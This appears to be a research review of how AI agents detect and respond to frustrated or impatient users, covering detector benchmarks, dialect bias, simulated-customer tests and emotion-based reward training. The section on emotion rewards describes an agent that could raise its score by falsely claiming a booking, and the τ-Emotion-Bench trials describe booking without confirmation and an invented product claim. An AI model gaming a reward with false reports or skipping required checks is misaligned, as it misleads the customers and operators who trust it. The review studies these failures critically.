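Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested detectors on 107 English conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. A user's message counted as dissatisfied if it came directly after such a reply, even if it showed no displeasure. This applied to 147 of the 824 messages (17.8%).

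The researchers scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. A detector gives every message a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector gets 100%, and one that scores messages at random gets 17.8%, the share of messages that are dissatisfied.

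Saito and colleagues tried two main approaches. A classifier learns or follows instructions to sort messages into dissatisfied and not dissatisfied. Outlier detection converts each text into a list of numbers and flags the ones that lie far from the rest. The researchers also varied what the detector could see. These are three of their twelve methods, with AUPRC in per cent:

| Method | ChatGPT's reply only | User's message only | Reply and message | Previous and current message |
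|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier (BERT-small) | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| Outlier detection (local outlier factor) | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

The best results are only about 15 points above chance. The small classifier did almost as well when given only ChatGPT's reply as when given the user's reaction to it. Much of the evidence that classifier could use was in the reply itself, so an agent that checks its own replies for mistakes might catch many of the same problems without estimating the user's mood.

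Comparing a message with the person's previous one raised the outlier method's score from 20.0 to 32.8. To see why, Saito and colleagues looked at 30 dissatisfied messages that were easier to detect when the previous message was included. These averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for messages that were easy to detect without it, and they differed more in style from what the person had written before. In one, a user had asked for an Instagram biography for a shop selling Apple Watches, got a long one, and replied only "shorter", which means little without the earlier request.

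Looking for a change in a user's messages doesn't help when the user shows dissatisfaction by repeating themselves. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". The outlier method missed the second message because it looked like the first, but a classifier caught it. Adding the previous message generally made little difference to the classifiers' scores or lowered them.

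GPT-5.1's score here differs greatly from GPT-4o's 96% recall on booking calls, although GPT-5.1 is the newer model. One likely reason is that outside experts can label only the frustration they can see. The difference may also arise because GPT-4o read entire conversations about one narrow task, while GPT-5.1 saw one or two messages from an open-ended chat. The sample is also small, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have made the trained methods look better than they are.

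### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a chat service receives 1,000 messages, and 178 show dissatisfaction, the same share as in Saito and colleagues' data. Its detector detects 60% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. Both rates are invented and are probably better than any method in that study achieved.

| | Dissatisfied | Not dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 107 | 123 | 230 |
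| No alarm | 71 | 699 | 770 |
| Total | 178 | 822 | 1,000 |

Only 107 of the 230 alarms are right, a precision of about 46%. The other 123 result from a seemingly low false alarm rate applied to a much larger group of people.

A planner should use the alarm to update its belief state. Before reading the message, the service could set the probability of dissatisfaction at 17.8%. An alarm raises this to 46%, and no alarm lowers it to about 9%.

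When 46% of the people who trigger an alarm are dissatisfied, the agent should prefer moves that do little harm if the person is content, such as writing a shorter reply or restating what it has understood so that the person can correct it. Transferring everyone who triggers an alarm would send 123 satisfied people to a human as well as 107 dissatisfied ones. Even if every dissatisfied person were frustrated, one alarm would not change the decision in the earlier train example, where the assistant stopped asking about the date only when the probability of frustration exceeded 62.5%.

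The agent should also use what it knows for certain. The clinic's assistant can see in its log that both appointment times it offered Maria were earlier than she had asked for. That is better evidence of a problem than a mood score, and it shows what to fix.

Precision gets much worse when negative utterances are rare. Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani's small speech model for live calls finds 49% of negative utterances and raises false alarms on 14% of the others. Its precision was 67% on a test set in which about a third of the utterances were negative. If only one utterance in 100 were negative, 10,000 utterances would produce 49 correct alarms and about 1,390 false ones, a precision of roughly 3%. A company therefore has to estimate how common negative utterances are in its own conversations before it decides what an alarm should trigger.

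None of these tests has a separate label for impatience, so they cannot show whether a detector would tell Tom from Maria.

### One-word answers on the telephone

Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, studied more than 2,000 follow-up calls that an automated agent made to eye patients. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in a widely used collection of acted emotional speech. A detector can therefore do well on the acted speech with little testing on the short answers that were most common in the calls.

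The researchers chose 30 calls that were likely to contain frustration, and annotators who could hear the recordings labelled 714 turns. Patients in two of the calls gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but the annotators labelled only one patient as frustrated. A detector that reads only those words cannot tell the two answers apart.

Five language models that accept audio judged each turn twice, once from the transcript and once from the recording. From the transcript, each model found only three or four of the 39 frustrated one-word turns. Human annotators could still judge one-word turns fairly consistently. In the calls with three annotators, all three agreed on 75% of them, compared with 79% of turns of eleven words or more. However, the annotators could listen to the surrounding conversation, while the models judged each turn alone. When the researchers gave the models up to six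 of the patient's earlier turns, accuracy from the transcript rose by only about two points.

When a detector raises no alarm after a one-word answer, that is almost no evidence that the caller isn't frustrated. In the 24 calls where the researchers kept every clearly labelled turn, 6.7% of one-word turns were frustrated. If a detector finds three of every 39 frustrated one-word turns, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of frustration only from 6.7% to about 6.2%.

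Audio helped some models under some instructions. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to pay attention to how the patient spoke, it found 23 of the 39, but it also raised 77 false alarms on the 278 calm one-word turns. It found four when given the same instructions for audio as for text. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash also found four, even when told to pay attention to delivery.

Michael and colleagues measured balanced accuracy over all turns. This is the average of the percentages of frustrated and calm turns that a model labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. When the models were instructed to attend to delivery, audio improved the two Gemini 2.5 models by an average of 3 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. It made the newer Gemini model 3.5 points worse and two small open models 9 to 11 points worse. A good model reading the transcript reached about 67%. A classifier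 given only the number of words in the turn reached 57.3%, so any detector for short turns should have to beat a word count.

A speech classifier trained on the clinical calls reached 71.6% overall but still found none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 calls with natural proportions. For now, a hospital that wants to know whether a patient's "No" was calm or strained would need to have a person listen or accept many false alarms.

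### Frustrated words and a frustrated voice

A real caller's words and voice usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one a model is responding to. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, varied them separately. They used a language model to reword 353 tasks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions so that they sounded frustrated and impatient, without changing the tasks themselves. A speech synthesiser read the original and reworded versions in a calm voice and in a frustrated voice, giving four clips per task and 1,412 in all.

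Eight models that take speech directly had to solve the task in each clip. In a separate request, they had to ignore the content and label the voice as neutral or frustrated.

The frustrated voice was subtle but audible. Ten people listened to excerpts with neutral wording and labelled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the calm ones as frustrated. Overall, 65.3% of their judgements were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the same excerpts, every model scored between 48% and 50%.

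Across the clips with neutral wording, no model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated more than 3.1% of the time. Yet seven of the eight recognised strong, acted anger in 73% to 100% of recordings, so they can detect obvious emotion in a voice. They also labelled a calm voice as frustrated in 40% to 75% of clips when the words were frustrated, although they were told to judge only the voice.

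Some information about the voice does get into the models. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models. Using activity from the layers that process sound, the classifiers could pick the frustrated clip out of a pair about two times in three. Using activity from just before the model answers, their accuracy fell to 61% for one model and to chance for the other.

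The frustrated voice made no detectable difference to seven of the eight models' accuracy on the tasks. Accuracy alone can't show whether those seven cope with frustration or fail to detect it. Luo and colleagues therefore sort results into four regimes, based on whether the model perceives frustration and whether its behaviour changes. They count frustration as perceived if the frustrated voice raises the share of "frustrated" labels by more than 10 percentage points, and behaviour as changed if accuracy moves by more than 5 points and the change is statistically significant.

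| Regime | Frustration perceived? | Accuracy changed? | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine robustness | Yes | No | All eight, for frustrated wording |
| Affect-driven drift | Yes | Yes | None |
| Unperceived invariance | No | No | Seven, for the frustrated voice |
| Unperceived sensitivity | No | Yes | One, for the frustrated voice |

MiMo-V2.6-Flash was the exception. Its accuracy rose by 7.7 points when the input was in the frustrated voice, even though it did not label that voice as frustrated. A test of emotion recognition alone would have missed this effect.

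If a model's answers stay the same only because it doesn't notice a caller's tone, that consistency may disappear once developers train models to notice tone. Answers might then get worse when a caller sounds annoyed, so developers would need to repeat the test for each new version.

All eight models recognised frustrated wording and answered just as accurately, but they did not change their style. That may be fine for a maths problem, but an agent meant to adapt needs more than robustness. If Maria complained to an assistant like this, it might well recognise her frustration and carry on in the same style.

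These results cover one mild, synthetic kind of frustration in English. A separate emotion recogniser also missed most of it, classifying 82% of the frustrated-voice clips as neutral. The clinical calls contained real frustration, but the models also made little use of the voice there unless the researchers told them to listen for it.

### Who gets misread

Detection errors affect some groups more than others. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared emotion detectors on tweets in General American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. For tweets with many AAVE features, they used only labels from African American annotators who speak AAVE.

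Among tweets that contained no anger, the popular detector SpanEmo wrongly found it in 25% of those in General American and 60% of those in the African American variety. GPT-4o mini made fewer such mistakes overall, but its false alarm rate for anger was 2.8 times as high for the African American variety, and it missed joy four times as often. Profanity affected the detectors' results more than it affected the African American annotators' labels. Only three such annotators took part, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, so the exact figures may not carry over to a customer-service chat, but it is still worrying that both detectors found false anger more often in the African American variety.

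In the example with 1,000 messages, a false alarm rate of 60% would produce 493 false alarms instead of 123. The harm depends on what the alarm triggers. An unnecessary apology wastes a few seconds, but a company that ends chats with customers flagged as angry, or records them as difficult, would treat some speakers worse because of their dialect.

Choosing annotators who resemble the users helps a little. In the study of social media posts, Li and colleagues compared annotators who shared the age group, gender and race of the post's author with annotators who differed on at least two of these. The similar annotators matched the authors' own labels better, scoring 0.32 against 0.28 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Telling language models about the author's background helped only marginally.

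Signs of dissatisfaction may also vary between languages. Saito and colleagues repeated their outlier tests in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, and the clear gain from comparing a message with the previous one did not reappear. Showing the detector ChatGPT's reply along with the message worked better in all three languages. One Japanese user repeated a request and added that ChatGPT had got it wrong, but reported no dissatisfaction. A Polish user who repeated a request almost word for word was dissatisfied, but the detector missed it. The researchers had only 29 messages in Spanish, 152 in Polish and 192 in Japanese, so they could not separate cultural differences from the effects of small samples.

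These comparisons cover languages, dialects and demographic groups, but they do not show how often detectors misclassify neurodivergent people. A detector tuned on other people could wrongly flag frustration in an autistic person who always writes bluntly, or in a person with ADHD who splits one thought into five short messages. Comparing each message with that person's usual way of writing might prevent some of these errors. The evidence for this is thin, because Saito and colleagues compared each message with only one earlier message, and the gain appeared only in English and mainly with outlier detection.

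## Tests of agents with simulated impatient users

Researchers test how agents cope with impatient people by putting them into live conversations with user simulators. A detector's score on recorded conversations does not measure this, because the agent cannot affect what a recorded user says next. With a simulator, researchers can have a customer make the same booking calmly and impatiently, and compare how often the agent gets it right in each case.

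### The same task in two tempers

The simulator follows written instructions. For Maria, these might state that she needs a check-up, can come only after six, and should give details only as they become relevant. A second version would add that she is short-tempered and in a hurry. The agent gets tools for searching and changing a test database, plus a written policy with rules such as getting a clear yes before booking anything. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result, so the agent gets no credit for a warm reply if the appointment is wrong.

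If two simulated customers differ only in patience, a fall in success must come from how the agent handles impatience. This requires both customers to give the agent the same facts. If the impatient Maria never mentions that she needs an evening slot, the test measures the effect of missing information as well as impatience.

The simplest way to simulate a difficult customer is to give a language model a description of one. In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) used GPT-4o to generate "challenging" characters, each with a personality, a style of interaction and a task. These characters caused more breakdowns in a booking system than ordinary ones did, although GPT-4o was also used to identify the breakdowns.

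In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of the model that simulated the customer, so they could vary how strongly it showed traits such as impatience. On their benchmark, τ-Trait, leading agents' success fell by 2% to 30% on average. That range covers several traits, including confusion, so it does not measure the effect of impatience alone.

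### Anger that builds during the conversation

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built a simulated customer who can become angry if the agent says it cannot do something, or if it still has not finished after the customer has supplied everything the agent needs. Shim and colleagues call this impatience, but much of it is closer to frustration, since it follows failures.

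Each event raises the probability of an outburst. The simulator picks at random among an insult, a threat (such as legal action or a complaint on social media) and a demand to hurry up, and it has three levels of anger. After the first outburst, the customer stays sarcastic for the rest of the conversation. Another component tracks which facts the customer has passed on and adds any missing ones before the conversation can end. The researchers reran every conversation in which something was still missing, so the customer's temper is almost the only thing this test changes.

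Five agents attempted 89 travel and restaurant bookings from MultiWOZ, a collection of task-oriented dialogues, and 157 airline and shop tasks from τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Each agent tried every task four times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | MultiWOZ, cooperative | MultiWOZ, impatient | τ-Bench, cooperative | τ-Bench, impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
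| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 26.7 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 41.0 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 47.5 | 21.8 | 17.8 |

Impatient users lowered the five agents' average success rate from 61% to 55% on MultiWOZ and from 30% to 27% on τ-Bench. Differences of two or three points for a single agent could be chance, but Llama's 15-point fall is too large for that. Users who kept changing the subject lowered the averages more, to 47% and 23%. These agents are old or small by late-2026 standards, so the size of the effect may be different now.

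All five agents apologised far more to impatient customers. For Qwen3-30B on MultiWOZ, the share of messages with an apology rose from 3% to 25%. Shim and colleagues suggest that apologies lower success by delaying the task, since an agent has only 30 steps to finish, but their other results give this explanation little support. GPT-4.1-mini's share of messages with an apology rose from 1% to 14%, but its success rate hardly fell. Raising the limit to 50 steps left Qwen3-30B's success rate with impatient customers at 41%, compared with 48% for cooperative ones.

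Impatient people often also write very short or unfinished messages. When the simulated customer did both, GPT-4.1-mini's success on MultiWOZ fell to 80%, compared with at least 88% for either habit alone. On τ-Bench, the combination lowered success from 45.5% to 38.1%, while each habit alone had almost no effect. An agent that passes separate tests of impatience and terse messages could therefore still do badly with somebody like Maria, whose replies get shorter as she gets more frustrated.

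Agents also handed impatient customers over to a human much more often. In an earlier set of 240 τ-Bench conversations, GPT-4.1-mini did this 17 times with cooperative customers and 87 times with impatient ones. Shim and colleagues then removed the option because such frequent handovers made it hard to measure anything else, so the success rates in the table are for agents that could not hand over. A clinic that allows handovers might have fewer wrong bookings but a longer queue for the receptionist.

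Including difficult customers in the training conversations reduced the drop in success with impatient customers. On MultiWOZ, a small model trained only on conversations with cooperative customers succeeded with 92% of cooperative customers and 85% of impatient ones. When trained on the same number of conversations with a mixture of cooperative and difficult customers, it succeeded with 94% and 90%.

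### τ-Emotion-Bench

The largest of these tests, *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, October 2026), has 580 tasks for ten kinds of service, including airlines, banks, telehealth and schools. The simulated customers have 22 emotions from five families: anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. Each emotion is paired with a level of politeness, urgency and trust, which makes 594 combinations. Because urgency is separate from emotion, a customer can be excited and in a hurry without being angry, like Tom with his train to catch. Singh and colleagues do not report success by level of urgency.

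The instructions also allow the customer to quit if, for instance, the agent ignores a need for reassurance, becomes pushy, or asks too many redundant questions. The agent scores −1 if the customer quits before the task is complete, and 0 for an ordinary failure.

Each agent tried every task three times. Singh and colleagues report the average success rate and the share of tasks that succeeded on all three tries. They ran the whole test twice, with different language models playing the customer. The rows here show a strong model, a small one, and the same small one after training on the researchers' own data:

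| Agent | Qwen3-235B as customer: average | All three tries | GLM-5.2 as customer: average | All three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 51.9% | 31.7% | 78.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 8.4% | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 38.1% | 19.8% | 54.7% | 37.5% |

GLM-5.3 was the best agent when GLM-5.2 played the customer. When Qwen3-235B played the customer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, averaging 55.9% but scoring only 32.2% on all three tries. All the agents had open weights, so the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not included.

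The gap between the two measures matters to a company because an agent that books correctly two times in three will still let down many customers. The failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If each GLM-5.3 attempt had the same independent 78.6% chance of success, the agent would succeed three times in a row on only about 49% of tasks. It did so on 66.5%, because it nearly always completed some tasks and nearly always failed others. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, GLM-5.3 succeeded three times in a row on 94% of retail tasks and 40% of telecom tasks.

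The results do not show how many of these failures emotion causes, because they cover only emotional customers, although Singh and colleagues also prepared a version of every task without emotion. The tasks are also long, requiring an average of 6.5 tool calls compared with 3 in τ-Bench, so agents might fail many of them even with calm customers. Agents can be inconsistent with calm customers too, so the gap between one success and three does not measure the effect of emotion either.

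Comparing one emotion with another does not solve the problem, because a language model chose an emotion to suit each task's request, so the emotions differ between services. The basketball tasks, for example, include only two emotions, both from the same family. The instructions also tell the customer to show the emotion "aggressively" in every message and to let it influence how much information they share. An angry customer may therefore withhold some facts, whereas Shim and colleagues made sure that their impatient customers gave all of them.

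When GLM-5.2 replaced the original model as the simulated customer, GLM-5.3's average score rose by 27 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 22, although the tasks and emotion instructions stayed the same. The four best agents were the same with both customers, so the test may be more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will satisfy real people.

### Misread requests and needless questions

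Singh and colleagues had a language model identify the faults in 6,961 failed conversations from eight agents. Most were ordinary mistakes. The most common was misunderstanding the request or a search result (16% of all faults). Others included doing things in the wrong order (14%), getting details wrong in a tool call (13%) and missing actions (12%). Ignoring a customer's need for reassurance made up less than 2% of faults in every service. These results suggest that the first step in helping an upset customer is to get the task right.

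Agents that did well tended to balance using tools with asking questions, and relying more on tools did not reliably help. Replies that expressed empathy also tended to come with more follow-up questions. When Singh and colleagues sorted the agents into groups, empathy was associated with lower success in every group when the customer was happy and in most groups when the customer was frightened. This does not prove that empathy caused the failures, since an agent may express more sympathy when a conversation is already going badly. Still, an agent serves a hurried customer poorly if it offers sympathy and then asks a question whose answer is in the database.

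Singh and colleagues' training method, Tracer, is meant to teach this balance. A capable agent made 7,048 attempts at new tasks with emotional simulated customers. The researchers selected 1,958 of these conversations for training, keeping only those in which the task succeeded and the customer did not quit in dissatisfaction. In principle, an agent that wears out the customer with questions loses its chance to succeed, so the selected conversations should contain fewer needless questions.

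As the table shows, this training raised the small model's average by 14 to 17 points. A version trained on only four services also improved on the other six, from 16.5% to 20.7%. But the customer's dissatisfaction may have contributed little to these gains. Only 526 of the 7,048 attempts ended with the customer quitting, whereas 3,799 failed in other ways. The paper does not compare Tracer with training on successful conversations in which the customer could not quit. About 59% of the selected conversations had an excited or peaceful customer, so the small model was trained on many more contented customers than angry ones.

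### Do agents skip checks when customers press them?

An impatient customer may push an agent to act before it has confirmed the details or checked who is asking. In the telecom tasks, Singh and colleagues found that 12% of all faults involved revealing information before completing a required check. They also counted policy violations, including actions without confirmation. More capable agents generally broke fewer rules, but even among stronger agents, the violation rate reached about 91% for some emotions in telecom and 67% in telehealth. The tests had no calm customers for comparison, so these figures cannot show that emotional pressure caused the violations.

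Shim and colleagues tested five agents on τ-Bench with both cooperative and impatient customers. The agents made 535 kinds of unneeded database change with cooperative customers and 527 with impatient ones. Failures to make a required change rose from 1,498 to 1,564. Impatience therefore did not make these agents more likely to take a wrong action, but if anything they more often failed to take a required one.

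An agent can book a flight without the customer's permission and still leave the database in the right state. In one of the human trials published with τ-Emotion-Bench, a person played an airline's agent serving an eager customer who kept demanding speed. The policy required the agent to list the booking details and get an explicit yes. The agent asked about bags, insurance and passengers, and the customer answered and demanded an immediate booking. The agent then booked the flight without stating the price, and charged the card on file before the customer had said how to pay. The booking matched the reference answer exactly.

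In another trial, an anxious customer asked whether a camera was rugged enough for outdoor use. The person playing the agent said yes, though the shop's record listed only the camera's price, resolution, colour and whether it was waterproof. The answer was mildly sycophantic and broke the policy against making up information. The database comparison would miss this too.

It is therefore still unknown whether agents skip safeguards under pressure. To find out, researchers would need to test each agent with calm and impatient versions of the same customer, and count confirmations and identity checks separately from the final result. It would also help if some customers explicitly told the agent to skip these checks, as a hurried person might.

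### How simulated customers differ from real ones

All these results depend on simulated customers behaving enough like real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to carry out 18 of τ-Bench's retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They compared these conversations with ones in which GPT-4o also played the customer.

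The simulated customers used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real people. They also asked questions more often, in 19% of messages compared with 10%. Telling the simulator to be less polite brought its results closer to those of some groups it had represented badly.

The simulated customers were also misleading about which tasks were hard. On tasks that the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39% of them. Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs each. When they changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76%.

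Conversations with simulated and real users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones. Real people misunderstood instructions or left things out more often. A developer who relies on simulation might keep correcting the agent's tool calls when the greater need is to help people who have explained themselves badly.

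The agent also succeeded less often with participants who spoke African American Vernacular English (39%) than with those who spoke Standard American English (51%). Simulated customers predicted results less accurately for the speakers of African American Vernacular English. If these speakers have to repeat themselves more often, they may have more cause for frustration, which a test with standard simulated customers would underestimate.

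Seshadri and colleagues did not ask anyone to be impatient, so their findings apply most directly to ordinary simulated customers. There is less evidence about angry ones. Human judges found Shim and colleagues' impatient customer more realistic than one created by instructions alone in 83% of comparisons, but none of these studies compared simulated anger with real customers' anger. Simulated anger may be too easy to notice, because a customer who displays anger in every message, as the τ-Emotion-Bench instructions require, gives an agent far more evidence than a caller who just says "No".

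### Customers rebuilt from recorded sessions

A simulator can also imitate a particular person from a recorded conversation. Replaying the person's old messages to a new agent would not work, because a complaint makes no sense if the new agent did not make the mistake. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) addresses this problem for programmers who work with coding agents.

Their system reads a recorded session and lists what the programmer wanted, what would satisfy each request, and what led them to make it or drop it. Suppose the programmer objected because the agent saved a change to the project too early. During a replay, the simulated programmer objects only if the new agent also saves the change too early. The simulated programmer gives up on a request if the agent makes no progress on it for several turns. This is closer to Maria's situation than instructing a simulated user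 to be angry, because the displeasure has a specific cause.

The score also takes account of the person's effort. It is

score = share of goals met × (messages the real person sent + 1) / (messages the simulated person sent + 1)

where neither count includes the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs nine further messages where the real programmer sent five, its score is 0.8 × 6/10 = 0.48. This penalises an agent for making somebody repeat a request, even if the work turns out well in the end.

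Kim and colleagues tested SWE-WhatIf on 89 recorded sessions, using a language model to rate how closely each simulated reply resembled the real one. SWE-WhatIf scored 53 out of 100. SWE-Together, an earlier simulator that chooses when to send the person's recorded messages, scored 51. When each simulator had to produce three replies in a row, SWE-WhatIf scored 45 and SWE-Together scored 40.

The second test is more relevant to frustration. The researchers told one agent to repeat the actions that the real programmer had objected to, and another to avoid them. The second agent should satisfy a realistic simulated programmer more easily than the first. With SWE-WhatIf, the second agent did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. With the other teams' simulators and a simple one given only the person's goals, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance. SWE-Together mostly let the agent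 continue when none of the recorded messages fitted, so it often failed to react to new mistakes.

In a separate study, 16 programmers judged simulated versions of themselves. Thirteen agreed their simulation made requests and reacted to the agent as they would. They marked 49% of its messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Five found it wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

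The method misses quiet frustration because Kim and colleagues assume that the programmer accepted anything they did not object to. The simulation therefore treats someone who disliked a result but said nothing as satisfied. The goals also come from the point at which the recording ended, even if the person stopped only because they had had enough. A simulated Maria built this way could object to a second afternoon appointment, because the real Maria did so in writing, but it would contain no information about why she closed the window.

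## Training agents on people's emotional reactions

In the tests with simulated customers, an agent's success depended on the state of a database. Some developers instead judge success by the customer's mood, and train agents to make people feel better. They use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out replies, each reply receives a reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded replies more likely.

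An assistant that uses frustration only as part of its belief state benefits from estimating it accurately, because a wrong estimate leads to a worse plan. If emotion is the reward, the assistant benefits from anything that raises the emotion score. It could raise a simulated Maria's score by finding her an evening appointment, but also by telling her that anyone would be annoyed, or by falsely saying it has booked her for half past six. If the simulated Maria can't check, the false claim may score as well as the real appointment.

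### LUSTER: emotion alongside a task

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a language model called LUSTER to find and book trains, restaurants and hotels. Before each reply, it goes through these steps:

1. It labels the user's emotion as neutral, fearful, dissatisfied, apologetic, abusive, excited or satisfied.
2. It picks the topic, such as trains.
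3. It tracks the task by filling in a form with what the user has asked for, such as a day and a destination.
4. It searches a database, which returns the number of matches and the details of the first one.
5. It picks an action, such as offering a train or asking for the departure station.
6. It picks an emotional stance: neutral, compassionate, apologetic, enthusiastic or appreciative.
7. It writes the reply.

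The model's later steps use the results of earlier ones, so the label "dissatisfied" can change the model's choice of action as well as its tone. The seven emotions don't include impatience, so the model cannot record that Tom is in a hurry but not upset.

LUSTER first learned to imitate human operators from 8,438 labelled conversations. It then practised on a simulated user that answers each reply and states an emotion, which counts as +1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. At each point in a conversation, the agent writes six alternative replies and the simulated user reacts to all of them. The reward for a reply is its emotion advantage:

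emotion advantage = (this reply's emotion score − average score of all the replies tried) / standard deviation of those scores

or, in symbols,

r = (M(e) − E[M(e)]) / σ(M(e))

where e is the emotion that the user shows next and M turns it into +1, 0 or −1.

Suppose one of six replies pleases Maria, two leave her neutral and three annoy her. The average score is −0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.75. The pleasing reply then has an advantage of about 1.8, the neutral ones 0.4 and the annoying ones −0.9. The neutral replies have a positive advantage because Maria was likely to be annoyed and they avoided it. If all six replies annoy her, they have no effect on training, so the agent isn't penalised for a mood that none of its replies could change.

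The emotion advantage only looks one reply ahead. A separate reward covers the whole conversation: −1 for each turn, then +80 if the task succeeds or −40 if it fails. Two small networks learn to predict this total. One predicts it from the current situation (V), and the other from the situation together with the action the agent has picked (Q). The difference, A = Q − V, is how much better that action is than the agent's usual choice. The combined reward is

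R = ρA + r, with ρ = 0.1

Success and failure are 120 points apart, so an action that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points has an A of about 12 and adds 1.2 to the reward. A clearly better emotional reaction adds about as much.

LUSTER's training settings also give little weight to a hurried person's time. A question that takes one extra turn loses a point, so asking it raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than 0.8 of a percentage point. Tom might well prefer to skip such a question and accept the small extra risk of failure.

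Feng and colleagues compared five versions of the system in 3,000 simulated conversations each. Sentiment is the average of the emotion scores, and the error rate measures how often a reply leaves out or invents information compared with the action the system picked.

| Version | Task success | Sentiment | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion, no reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
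| Emotion and stance steps added | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Then trained on emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Then trained on task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Then trained on both (LUSTER) | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training on emotion alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the simulated user may react well even to a reply with missing or invented information. Most of LUSTER's gain in success came from the task reward. Adding the emotion reward raised success by another 1.1 points. With 3,000 conversations per version, that difference could be due to chance.

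The emotion-only reward did not harm every model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a weaker language model, Phi-3.5-mini, training on emotion alone raised success from 47.5% to 49.8%. The combined reward again gave the highest success, 51.2%, but sentiment was lower than with the task reward alone. The simulated user is only a rough guide to real feelings, scoring 52% on a measure that combines precision and recall when predicting emotions.

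Paid participants then tried three systems and rated their own feelings from 1 to 5. LUSTER averaged 4.22, the version without emotion or reinforcement learning 4.05, and an older emotional system built from separate parts 3.86. Participants reported that they got everything they needed in 91%, 88% and 83% of conversations, respectively. LUSTER was significantly better than the older system, but its lead of 3 percentage points over the version without emotion could easily be chance, with about 100 ratings each. That version also lacked the task reward, so the trial can't show which of the two rewards helped.

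LUSTER differed from the version without emotion more clearly in its behaviour than in its ratings. It asked for clarification in 73% of conversations, compared with 53% for the other version, and closed warmly in 22%, compared with 10%. Apologies and repairs were only slightly more common, at 22% compared with 19%. In one repair, a participant wanted a train, but LUSTER brought up a postcode and phone number left over from an earlier search. When the participant objected, LUSTER apologised once, named a train and offered to book it.

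The extra questions were not always useful. When one participant had received all the requested information and wrote "ok cool thanks!", LUSTER asked for the day, departure point and destination. The participants also wrote much more tersely than the simulated users, sometimes opening with just "Train." Training on the wordier simulated users gives a system little practice with such messages.

### RLVER: emotion as the whole reward

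Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, removed the task reward altogether. Their agent, a small language model from the Qwen2.5 family, plays a friend who offers emotional support. Another language model plays the user, following a description of the person's character, situation, goal and hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and answers. A conversation lasts up to ten turns and ends early if the score falls to zero. The reward is

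reward = final emotion score / 100

so a conversation that ends at 70 earns 0.7, however the agent got there. The researchers call the score "verifiable" because it follows from written reasoning steps that people can inspect. It is still one language model's estimate of how an imaginary person feels.

On a test with similar simulated users, training raised the model's average score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended below 10 points fell from 76% to 9%. The same language model played the users in training and in the test, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that model's particular reactions. In everyday small talk, which the training did not include, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

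The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Without that step, a model trained the same way scored only 61.7. The training had little effect on other skills. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 77.8% to 76.6% and instruction-following from 70.4% to 68.6%, while programming improved slightly.

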